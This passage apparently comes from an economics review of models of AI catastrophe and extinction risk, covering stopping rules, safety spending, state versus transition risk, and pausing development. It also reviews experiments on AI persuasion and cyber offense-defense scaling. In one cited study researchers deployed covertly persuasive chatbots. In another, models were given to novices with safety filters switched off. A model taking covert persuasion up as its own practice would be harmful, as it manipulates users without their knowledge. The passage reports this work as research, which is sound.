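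The planner reaches the same decision in either unit, because changing the unit changes both the gain and the loss. In welfare terms, the loss stays nearly constant while the gain shrinks to meet it, whereas in goods both grow but the loss grows faster and eventually equals the gain. She goes wrong only if she mixes the two units. For example, she would never stop if she compared a gain in goods that keeps growing with a fixed extinction loss of $2,400 a year, on the grounds that extinction can happen only once.

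### How long to use a technology that might kill everyone

Jones works out the best length of use for three values of γ, assuming 10% growth.

| γ | Years of use at a 1% hazard rate | Consumption compared with today | Probability of extinction | Years of use at a 2% hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% | 0 |

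At a hazard rate of 2%, the planner should not use AI at all, whatever the value of γ, because g/δ is then 5, less than the six years of consumption that a year of life is already worth. The cutoff is a hazard rate of about 1.7%. Jones describes the 1% and 2% rates as "completely made up", so we can't use the table to decide whether to use AI. But it does show that the decision depends heavily on a difference in risk that nobody can currently measure.

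People with different incomes would also disagree about the same technology. Suppose γ is 2, the hazard rate is 1% and everyone's consumption would grow at 10%. Someone who consumes half the average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and would want to use AI for about 11 years, accepting an 11% risk of extinction, while someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of consumption and would not want to use AI at all.

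### Faster growth

If extinction behaved like the fixed damages in Acemoglu and Lensman's appendix, faster progress would strengthen the case for using AI. The stopping rule gives these results at a hazard rate of 1%.

| Growth while AI is in use | Years of use, γ = 2 | Probability of extinction, γ = 2 | Years of use, log utility | Probability of extinction, log utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 4% | 40 | 33% |
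| 20% | 5.5 | 5% | 70 | 50% |
| 50% | 4.0 | 4% | 88 | 59% |

With log utility, the planner always uses the technology for longer when growth is faster, though never for more than 100 years. With γ = 2, doubling growth from 10% to 20% adds only about a year. She uses it longest, for 5.6 years, when growth is about 17%. Above that rate, people become rich sooner and have less reason to keep taking the risk. Faster growth still leads her to let consumption rise further, to three times today's level at 20% growth and about seven times at 50%, but she doesn't always accept more risk.

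In these figures, the hazard rate stays constant as growth speeds up, although a more capable technology might also be more likely to cause a disaster.

### When the technology also lengthens lives

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly hazard with a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows at 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite. AI may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

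| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, while longer lives raise it by about 24 points. If AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2%, the acceptable risk under the same formula would still be 26%.

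Longer lives make such a difference because extra years of life, unlike extra goods, do not lose their value as people get richer. Jones points out that they are in the same units as the risk of extinction, since both change the chance of being alive in a given year. A planner therefore soon has little reason to accept more risk if faster progress mostly brings more goods, but she may accept much more if it also brings cures for cancer and heart disease.

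Jones assumes the halved death rate instead of estimating it. The model also compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. A planner who could wait might get the same cures later at a lower risk, and Jones accepts that it may be best to delay until more safety work would no longer reduce the risk.

### Catastrophes that take a share of consumption

In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) model catastrophes such as nuclear terrorism or a pandemic as events that permanently reduce consumption by a random fraction. In their model, the share of consumption that society would permanently give up to eliminate such a threat stays constant as the economy grows.

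A simple version has two periods with equal consumption, no discounting and γ = 2. If a catastrophe is certain to halve consumption in the second period, avoiding it is worth 33% of consumption in each period. A society ten times as rich would also give up 33%, so the loss in goods is proportional to consumption. The welfare loss is a tenth as large for the richer society, because it is still comfortable after the cut.

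Martin and Pindyck assume that prevention also costs a constant share of consumption, so growth doesn't make it easier to afford. If prevention instead cost a fixed amount of goods, a society too poor to prevent a catastrophe could later find prevention well worth the cost.

*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) extends the model to events that kill people but leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. Martin and Pindyck value a life at about seven times lifetime consumption, in line with the average of many estimates. With γ = 2, the social loss from one death then equals the loss from cutting that person's consumption by 88%. A pandemic that killed 5% of the population, about the share the Spanish flu killed in Europe and the United States, would be as bad as a 26% cut in everyone's consumption. They find that avoiding major pandemics is worth more than 10% of consumption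 every year.

Martin and Pindyck keep the multiple at seven however rich people become, while Jones's v rises with consumption, because they treat death differently. Jones gives death a welfare of zero, whatever the person owned. Martin and Pindyck assume that society gets some welfare from a dead person's wealth, which may pass to children or others, and that this welfare changes with the level of consumption. Their assumption is reasonable for a pandemic with many survivors, but Jones's fits extinction better because nobody would be left to inherit.

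Evidence on how much people pay for safety supports neither assumption. Researchers usually estimate the value of a life from choices such as taking a riskier job for higher pay. Martin and Pindyck cite estimates that this value rises by only 0.5% to 0.6% when income rises by 1%, which they note is inconsistent with a γ above 1. The next table applies each assumption to Jones's example, where a year of life is initially worth 6, after consumption has risen by 57%.

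| How the value of a year of life grows | Value in goods | Value in years of consumption | Choice at 10% growth and a 1% hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 0.55% for each 1% of income | 7.7 | 4.9 | Continue |
| In proportion to consumption | 9.4 | 6.0 | Continue |
| As with log utility | 10.1 | 6.5 | Continue |
| As with γ = 2 | 15.7 | 10.0 | Stop |

In the first two rows, the planner would never stop, because v never rises to 10. Jones's cautious result with γ = 2 therefore requires the value of life to grow about four times as fast, in percentage terms, as those estimates suggest. The estimates come from people facing small risks at today's incomes, so they may be a poor guide to what a much richer society would pay to avoid extinction, but they are still a reason to doubt the exact figure of four and a half years.

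### Two kinds of fixed loss in climate economics

Climate economists have had a similar debate about the two forms of damage that Weitzman compared. The usual form, called multiplicative, removes a fixed share of consumption, while the additive form removes a fixed amount of welfare. Weitzman thought the multiplicative form suited harms that people can offset with money, such as higher food prices and more need for air conditioning. He thought the additive form suited the loss of things that wealth can't easily replace, such as health and biodiversity.

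The multiplicative and additive forms give the same answer at today's consumption, but their answers differ more as people get richer. In Weitzman's example, avoiding 4°C of warming is worth 7.5% of consumption today in either form. After 150 years of 2% growth, people would be about 20 times as rich. They would still give up 7.5% of consumption to avoid that warming in the multiplicative form, but 62% in the additive one. Weitzman also cites the economists Sterner and Persson, who put an equivalent of the additive form into a leading climate model and found that it justified much stricter limits on emissions.

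Rezai, van der Ploeg and Withagen (2014), in *Economic Growth and the Social Cost of Carbon*, also called their damages additive but reached the opposite conclusion. In their model, warming destroys an amount of goods that does not grow with the economy. As output rises, the harm becomes a smaller share of it and easier to make up for. The social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the harm from one more unit of emissions, was about half as large as with multiplicative damages. The best policy was therefore weaker, switching to clean energy later and leaving less fossil fuel in the ground.

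"Additive" covers two different assumptions. Growth makes a loss fixed in goods less important, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's appendix, but it makes people willing to pay a larger share of their income to avoid a loss fixed in welfare. The gap between the two results also reflects the models, since Weitzman took economic growth as given, while Rezai and colleagues let investment and energy use respond to policy. But without growth, Weitzman's gap between the additive and multiplicative forms would disappear.

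### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Even if society is going to develop AI anyway, spending to make extinction less likely can still be worthwhile. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the response to Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

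In the model, the risk of extinction comes once, after ten years, and is 1% if society does nothing. Spending can remove at most half of this risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. This baseline puts no value on future generations.

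Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

These figures, from a March 2025 draft, are too high under the model's own assumptions, because the equation for optimal spending includes the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point. Jones values people's remaining life after those ten years at about 120 years of consumption, so this reduction is worth only about 0.4 years of GDP.

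With all ten years of cost included, optimal spending in the baseline is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Optimal spending is about 8% of GDP a year at a 5% risk and about 16% at a 10% risk. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% and 10%, which could still justify a large budget, but the case for it would depend on risks several times larger than the 1% that Jones chose as a conservative baseline. The simulations use the same equation, so they also overstate optimal spending.

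### People who are not yet born

The baseline leaves out people who might live later, though extinction would also prevent them from existing. When Jones adds one future generation, as large as today's population and with whole lives ahead of it, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. With the full cost included, it rises from zero to about 5%. If the risk is only 1%, spending anything in this example is therefore justified only when people not yet born are counted.

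Counting future people does not change the stopping rule in the first model. They would enjoy all the growth that today's risk makes possible, so adding more of them increases the gain and the loss equally. Counting them does matter in the spending model, because people alive today pay the whole cost but share the benefit with future generations.

In the model with a single risk at adoption, the effect of giving more weight to the future depends on whether AI lengthens lives. Jones lowers the discount rate, net of births, from 1% to −0.45%. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not affect the death rate, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves it. This is partly because the model holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. But even with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting,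 a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double lifespans, because twice as many people would then be alive at any time.

Few people would accept that gamble, perhaps partly because they see extinction as more than a large number of deaths. Jones's planner regards a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. But only the second disaster is certain to leave survivors who could have children and rebuild. Jones acknowledges that many people see the two risks differently, and that treating them differently could lower the acceptable risk of extinction.

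## When capability raises the probability of disaster

In the main models so far, a more capable technology never makes a disaster more likely. But if the only possible disaster would end civilization, its severity can't grow, so capability can affect only its probability. Faster progress may then make people safer or less safe, depending on how the danger arises.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from transition risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk builds up with each year that society spends at a given level of technology. For example, every year that countries keep nuclear weapons ready to launch brings some chance of nuclear war. Transition risk comes from moving to a new level. A laboratory takes such a risk when it creates a new virus, and the risk may be the same whether it does so this year or in ten years.

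### Less time at each dangerous level

If a stage of technology carries a hazard of 1% a year and lasts ten years, the probability of a catastrophe during it is 9.5%. If faster progress shortens the stage to five years, the probability falls to 4.9%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalize this example. They write A for the overall level of technology and δ(A) for the hazard at that level. Cumulative risk is then

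∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A)/(dA/dt) dA.

The left side adds up the hazard year by year, and the right side adds it up over levels of technology. Each level contributes its hazard divided by the speed at which society passes through it, so doubling the speed halves the contribution.

If the hazard never falls toward zero, or falls too slowly, its sum over time is infinite. A catastrophe is then certain eventually, and faster progress can't make it more likely. If the sum is finite, faster progress reduces it. With state risk alone, an acceleration therefore cannot raise cumulative risk, and a permanent one may turn an infinite sum into a finite one. A permanent halt makes the sum infinite, because the hazard then stays fixed above zero. At 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 37%, and the chance of surviving five centuries is below 1%.

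The benefit of speed can take decades to appear. Suppose technology has to pass through two stages before it becomes safe, the first with a hazard of 0.5% a year and the second with a hazard of 2% a year. Each stage lasts 20 years at the current pace and ten at twice that pace.

| Years from now | Probability of a catastrophe by then, current pace | Probability of a catastrophe by then, twice the pace |
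|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 10% | 22% |
| 30 | 26% | 22% |
| 40 | 39% | 22% |

Someone who looked only 20 years ahead would conclude that faster progress had more than doubled the risk. A reader made a similar point in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of an early draft of Aschenbrenner's model. The reader said that faster growth seemed to increase the risk of extinction over the first hundred years, and that many people who worry about AI expect the danger to have either passed or ended in disaster by then.

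If society reaches the more dangerous stage sooner, it must also become safe sooner. If it reached that stage ten years early but still became safe only in year 40, it would spend 30 years instead of 20 at 2%, and the probability of a catastrophe would rise from 39% to 48%.

### Why a richer society buys more safety

This argument doesn't explain why the hazard should ever fall. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, it may continue to do so. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce the danger, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning risky production methods. If she gave up nothing, people would consume A. She lets them consume a share x of it, so consumption is C = xA, and the hazard is

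δ = δ̄A^α x^β.

The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of danger. In the numerical example, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard if x stays the same, while halving x cuts the hazard by three quarters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, which means society can always become safer by putting all of its growth into safety. In the example, if technology doubles and consumption stays the same, x halves and the hazard also halves.

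At first the planner gives up nothing, because people are poor and extra consumption is worth a lot to them. The hazard rises with technology. Once she starts making sacrifices, the best policy keeps the hazard at

δ = C^(1−γ)/(βv).

Here v is the value of civilization's future in units of welfare, and γ again measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The numerator is the welfare people gain per percentage point of extra consumption, for small increases. When γ is above 1, this gain shrinks as people get richer, while v keeps rising toward a maximum. The acceptable hazard therefore keeps falling. With γ at 1.5, a society that has become four times as rich accepts at most half the hazard it did before.

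Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall in risk an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with pollution that first grows and then shrinks as countries develop. Their simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The annual existential risk reaches about 0.1% in 2024, peaks at just under 0.2% around 2049, and in the long run halves about every 170 years. Consumption then grows at only 0.8% a year, although technology grows at 2%, because a rising share of output goes into safety.

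In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the probability of surviving forever from 2024 onward is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology in 2024 would immediately raise the hazard by 22% but increase the probability of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the parameters to produce a hazard of 0.1% and a peak around 2049, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

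Expecting faster growth also leads the planner to accept less danger now, because the future is worth more to her if people will be richer. If technology grew more slowly, by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, the hazard in this example would fall so slowly that a catastrophe would be certain.

All of this requires γ to be above 1. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, so the cumulative risk is infinite. With γ below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level. If γ were 0.5, with the other values unchanged, that level would be 0.5% a year, and civilization would last another 200 years on average after reaching it. Halting progress at the 2024 hazard would give it 1,000 years on average. Neither path leads to permanent survival, but faster progress brings the end closer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite macroeconomic studies that put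 γ above 1, but Martin and Pindyck cite estimates of the value of life that are inconsistent with that.

### Danger from the step itself

A planner can't escape transition risk by moving faster, since moving is what causes it. To include it, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the speed of progress as well as the level of technology:

δ = δ̄A^α (dA/dt)^ζ x^β.

Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard by 2^ζ and halves the time spent at each level. If policy does not change, the cumulative risk while moving from one level to another is therefore multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). The table applies this to a stage that takes ten years at a hazard of 1% a year.

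| Exponent ζ | Yearly hazard at twice the pace | Probability of a catastrophe over ten years at the current pace | Probability of a catastrophe over five years at twice the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (state risk only) | 1.0% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1.5 | 2.8% | 9.5% | 13% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 9.5% | 18% |

Acceleration lowers the risk if the exponent ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ equals 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. An exponent of 1 means that each experiment is equally dangerous however many others are under way. The exponent would be above 1 if simultaneous experiments were more dangerous than successive ones, perhaps because researchers had no time to learn from one before starting the next.

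Jones's 2016 article contains a "Russian roulette" model with an exponent of 1, in which each new discovery risks catastrophe. Suppose that every doubling of technology carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. Ten doublings then carry an 18% chance, whether they take 50 years or 500, so slowing down only postpones the danger. Stopping after five doublings limits the chance to about 10%. A complete halt can therefore reduce transition risk even when a slowdown can't, and in Jones's model a planner with γ above 1 eventually stops. His later model of AI and extinction has the same exponent.

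A halt is less attractive if the technology that already exists poses state risk. In the abstract of their December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and reduces cumulative risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business writer's commentary on that version, quotes the paper's result that if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, the safest growth rate may be finite but stays above zero as long as any state risk remains.

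To see why, suppose that in the same ten-year stage the yearly hazard is 0.8% from state risk and 0.2% from transition risk, with ζ equal to 2. At the current pace, cumulative risk is 0.10. At twice the pace, the state part falls from 0.08 to 0.04 and the transition part rises from 0.02 to 0.04, for a total of 0.08. At four times the pace, the total is back to 0.10. The safest pace is twice the current one. If the two hazards were swapped, the safest pace would be half the current one. In either case, the state part would grow without limit as the pace approached zero.

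Policy can make speed safer still. Once the planner has begun to give up consumption, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

With β and γ both equal to 2, the limit is 3. Suppose ζ is 2 and progress temporarily doubles in speed. If policy did not change, the risk of disaster while passing through a given range of technology would double. The planner instead reduces the risk by about a fifth, but to do so she cuts consumption by 37% for as long as the acceleration lasts, and it is hard to imagine a government doing that in peacetime.

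The higher limit also depends on how safety measures work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that one measure can protect against several experiments at once. This is reasonable for monitoring wastewater to detect new diseases, which costs the same however many laboratories are at work. The assumption doesn't fit protective equipment, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner present the model as a sketch and conclude only that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous.

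### Safety that does not keep up

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own argument about state risk. Suppose that safety improves at a pace that does not depend on technology, as it might if it relied on treaties or institutions that take years to build however fast the laboratories work. The hazard is A × x, where A grows with technology as (1 + t)^k and x falls as (1 + t)^(−2). With k at 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the probability of survival is 14%. With k at 1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. Halting technological progress (k = 0) would be safer than either, with a 37% probability of survival.

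The earlier argument fails because only some of the factors that determine the hazard have sped up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the argument applies to a balanced acceleration, in which protective technologies and policies arrive sooner along with dangerous ones. They also accept that speeding up vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may well improve safety more than changing the pace of everything.

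They answer the counterexample by arguing that policy usually responds to technology. A planner who sees the hazard rising faster will reduce x faster, even if she cares little about the distant future. In their view, slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefit of becoming rich sooner. But they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments already spend far less on preventing such catastrophes than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. Assuming a single planner for the whole world also leaves out the competition between firms and countries that may keep safety spending low. The argument is strongest for dangers that voters notice and governments can reduce by spending money, and I would not extend it to AI without evidence that policy keeps pace.

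The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned whether the danger will pass. People who care about the distant future often believe in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad objects that they rarely defend this belief. According to an online *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considers Aschenbrenner's 2020 model the best argument for it, but points out that consumption drives the risk in that model, while the most worrying risks probably come from advancing technology.

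Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this criticism, and it does tie the hazard directly to technology, but it still assumes that β is greater than α. If β were smaller, putting all growth into safety would not stop the hazard from rising, and a catastrophe would be certain unless consumption fell to zero. They defend the assumption by pointing out that if it were false, speeding or slowing growth would make no difference to survival, which is a reason to act as if the assumption were true but not evidence that it is.

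### Pacing AI while safety research catches up

In the growth models, safety comes from wealth and takes generations. Gan's 2026 models of AI development cover a period of months, and safety comes from research. Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. The monthly hazard is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

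The first term in the brackets is state risk and the second is transition risk, which Gan calls step hazard. The second term is proportional to speed, so it corresponds to ζ = 1. Slowing down therefore adds months of state risk and leaves total transition risk unchanged, unless researchers use the extra time to learn how to make AI safer. S is the stock of this safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of risk at every later level.

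Gan (2026) calibrates the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* to a scenario in which full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, half from state risk and half from transition risk. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and Gan does not use them as estimates.

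A year of safety research at the usual rate multiplies all later hazards by 0.36. If a lab paused for that year at the beginning, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 40%. This benefit is an input to the model, because Gan chose the rate of learning to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict risk limits would reduce the probability to 40%. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

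The equations are more useful for deciding when to pause. The table shows the effect of a one-month pause during which safety research continues at its usual rate, assuming state risk makes up half of the danger at every level.

| Capability at the pause | Month reached at full speed | Cumulative risk added by a month's wait | Later cumulative risk removed by a month's learning |
|---|---|---|---|
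| 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 17 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

An early pause adds almost no risk because weak systems pose little danger, and most of the risk is still ahead, where new knowledge can reduce it. From about month 16, a pause does more harm than good, since it prolongs exposure to a dangerous system when little risk remains to be reduced. This depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when capability reaches 1. If the danger continued beyond that point, late pauses would be more useful.

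Gan also asks whether a regulator can promise both to cap the monthly hazard and to limit delay to 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the cap. Safety research would have to halve it almost six times, which takes at least 17 months even with all of the lab's compute. The limit on delay allows 30 months of development in total, so the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as in the calibration.

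A lab can keep both by doing only safety research at first and then repeating the full-speed path. Since compute doubles every six months, a lab that starts capability research a year late can match the original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and much of the rest can go to safety. In the scenario, a policy of this kind leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The policy works if safety research is about a fifth more productive than the minimum any policy would need.

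A lab can also expand safety research without slowing capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a lab that takes the extra compute from its customers. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less pessimistic scenario. With the same limit on lost services, the best rule that also slowed capability research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point. The lab should give safety research a larger share of compute early on, whereas a planner in the growth models spends more on safety as society gets richer. The timing differs partly because knowledge gained early protects every later stage, and partly because the period of danger in Gan's model is short.

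A delay by one country can increase the risk of catastrophe. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a rival six months behind catches up with a paused leader in 12 months. Some rules that reduce the leader's own probability of causing a catastrophe, such as a ceiling on monthly risk, raise the probability for the world because they slow the leader late in development, when the rival can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability.

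### Faster research and slower adoption

Growing severity and growing probability can lead to opposite advice about the same technology. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner responds to faster progress by adopting the technology later when proportional damages are large and growth is already close to the discount rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner, facing state risk, has reason to welcome faster progress because it takes society through the dangerous levels sooner.

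The papers disagree partly about how safe it is to wait, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume the old technology is harmless. In year 40 of their faster case, the new technology would add 1.05 to the example sector's yearly output but bring an expected loss of 1.72, so the sector should wait. If the old technology also carried an expected loss of more than 0.67 a year, and the new one would remove it, the sector should adopt at once.

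If the disaster is extinction, a stuck sector's damages can't grow afterward, so that growth is no longer a reason for caution.

The two kinds of planner also control different things. Acemoglu and Lensman take the pace of progress as given and ask how widely to use the technology, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask what happens if that pace changes. In principle, society could speed up research and still restrict use. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner does something similar when she bans risky production methods, and they stress that they are not arguing against regulation.

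But research and use are hard to separate completely. People become rich enough to pay for more safety only if they use the new technology, so widely restricting its use would weaken the main reason for expecting the hazard to fall. If some sectors are already stuck with a harmful technology, faster research increases their losses even if no other sector adopts it.

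## Which real harms grow with capability

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage from disinformation, cyberattacks and other dangers of AI would grow in proportion to its capability, but they do not measure whether it does.

Researchers have since run large experiments on some of these dangers. They weren't trying to test the assumption, but their results give some evidence about how severity changes with capability, what limits the harm, and whether the same capability helps people protect themselves.

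### Persuasion

Disinformation works by changing minds, which experiments can measure directly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on about 77,000 British adults. The strongest models moved people's political opinions by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, and each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. For a model that starts at 10 points, that is a gain of about 16%, so persuasion grows as computing power raised to an exponent of about 0.06, and damages that grew this slowly would be almost fixed.

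But Acemoglu and Lensman measure capability by productivity, not computing power. If ten times the computing power doubled a model's productivity in ordinary work, the exponent would be about 0.2. It would reach 1 only if productivity, too, rose by 16%.

Training methods also affect persuasiveness. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o were about the same size but differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the gain Hackenburg and colleagues expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found differences among seven leading models, although as a group they outperformed ordinary campaign advertisements.

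Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of people, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. AI was more persuasive than every group, apparently because it made more factual claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, moved opinion by a little under 10 points instead of about 14, and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Three times as many claims had about 1.4 times the effect, so the effect grew roughly as the number of claims to the power 0.3.

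AI's effect on opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. AI also raised charitable donations by 21 pence per person out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. Disinformation would therefore cause the lasting damages in Acemoglu and Lensman's model only if people kept encountering it.

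In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.49 points. In a hypothetical vote, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points and the covert persuasion by about one, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

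Exposure explains part of this gap. In the group with the covertly persuasive chatbot, 40% of people never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. If the chatbot influenced only the other 60%, it moved them by about 0.08 points each, still a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark evidently persuades less than a whole conversation, and a more capable model could not easily expand the remark into a conversation without people noticing.

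The same skill can correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which talking to AI substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, people could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Protection may therefore depend more on the companies that train and deploy the models than on their users.

This evidence favors an exponent well below 1 for the effect of a single conversation. The damage to a democracy could follow a different pattern, because a one-point shift in opinion wouldn't change the outcome of most elections but can decide a close one.

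### Attack and defense in software

A tool that finds flaws in software helps an attacker exploit them and a defender fix them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked which side gains when both become better at finding flaws. The dangerous flaws are those that the attacker knows about and the defender does not. If the software contains N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, the expected number of dangerous ones is

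S = A(N − D)/N.

Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10 at random. On average, the defender will have found one of the attacker's 10, which leaves nine that only the attacker has found. The table extends this example to better tools and less diligent defenders.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Dangerous flaws if the defender finds as many | If the defender finds half as many | If the defender finds none |
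|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 80 | 16 | 48 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

If both sides improve equally, better tools help the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and help the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. Going from 10 flaws each to 20 raises the number of dangerous flaws by 78%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.8. As both sides keep improving, the exponent falls to zero and then becomes negative. The danger keeps growing in proportion to capability only if the defender does not search at all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises this concern about organizations that invest little in security, and points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies pay for defense.

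The model also assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. If they found as many as the attacker but fixed only half of them, the number of dangerous flaws would follow the third column of the table and never fall. New software also adds flaws, so defenders have to find them faster than programmers create them. But if AI tools tended to find the same flaws for attackers and defenders, defenders would do better than the table shows.

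The number of software flaws reported each year can't show whether attackers or defenders are winning. Defenders know about a flaw once it is reported, so the number would rise if they were catching up. The number of flaws that attackers exploit is more informative, but it measures how often attacks succeed, not how much damage each one does, which depends on what the software controls.

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern wherever a defender has a limited number of points to protect. An invading army can break through a thinly held border by massing its troops at one point, but this becomes harder once the defender has enough troops to hold the whole line. They think the pattern may also apply to drone swarms but probably not to missile defense.

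The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a shift in the balance between attack and defense toward attackers can make harm more likely or more severe. Some fields may favor attackers no matter how much both sides improve. For example, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a somewhat weaker model.

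### Biology

AI could make a biological attack more likely by helping untrained people do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. The participants worked without guidance for 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus.

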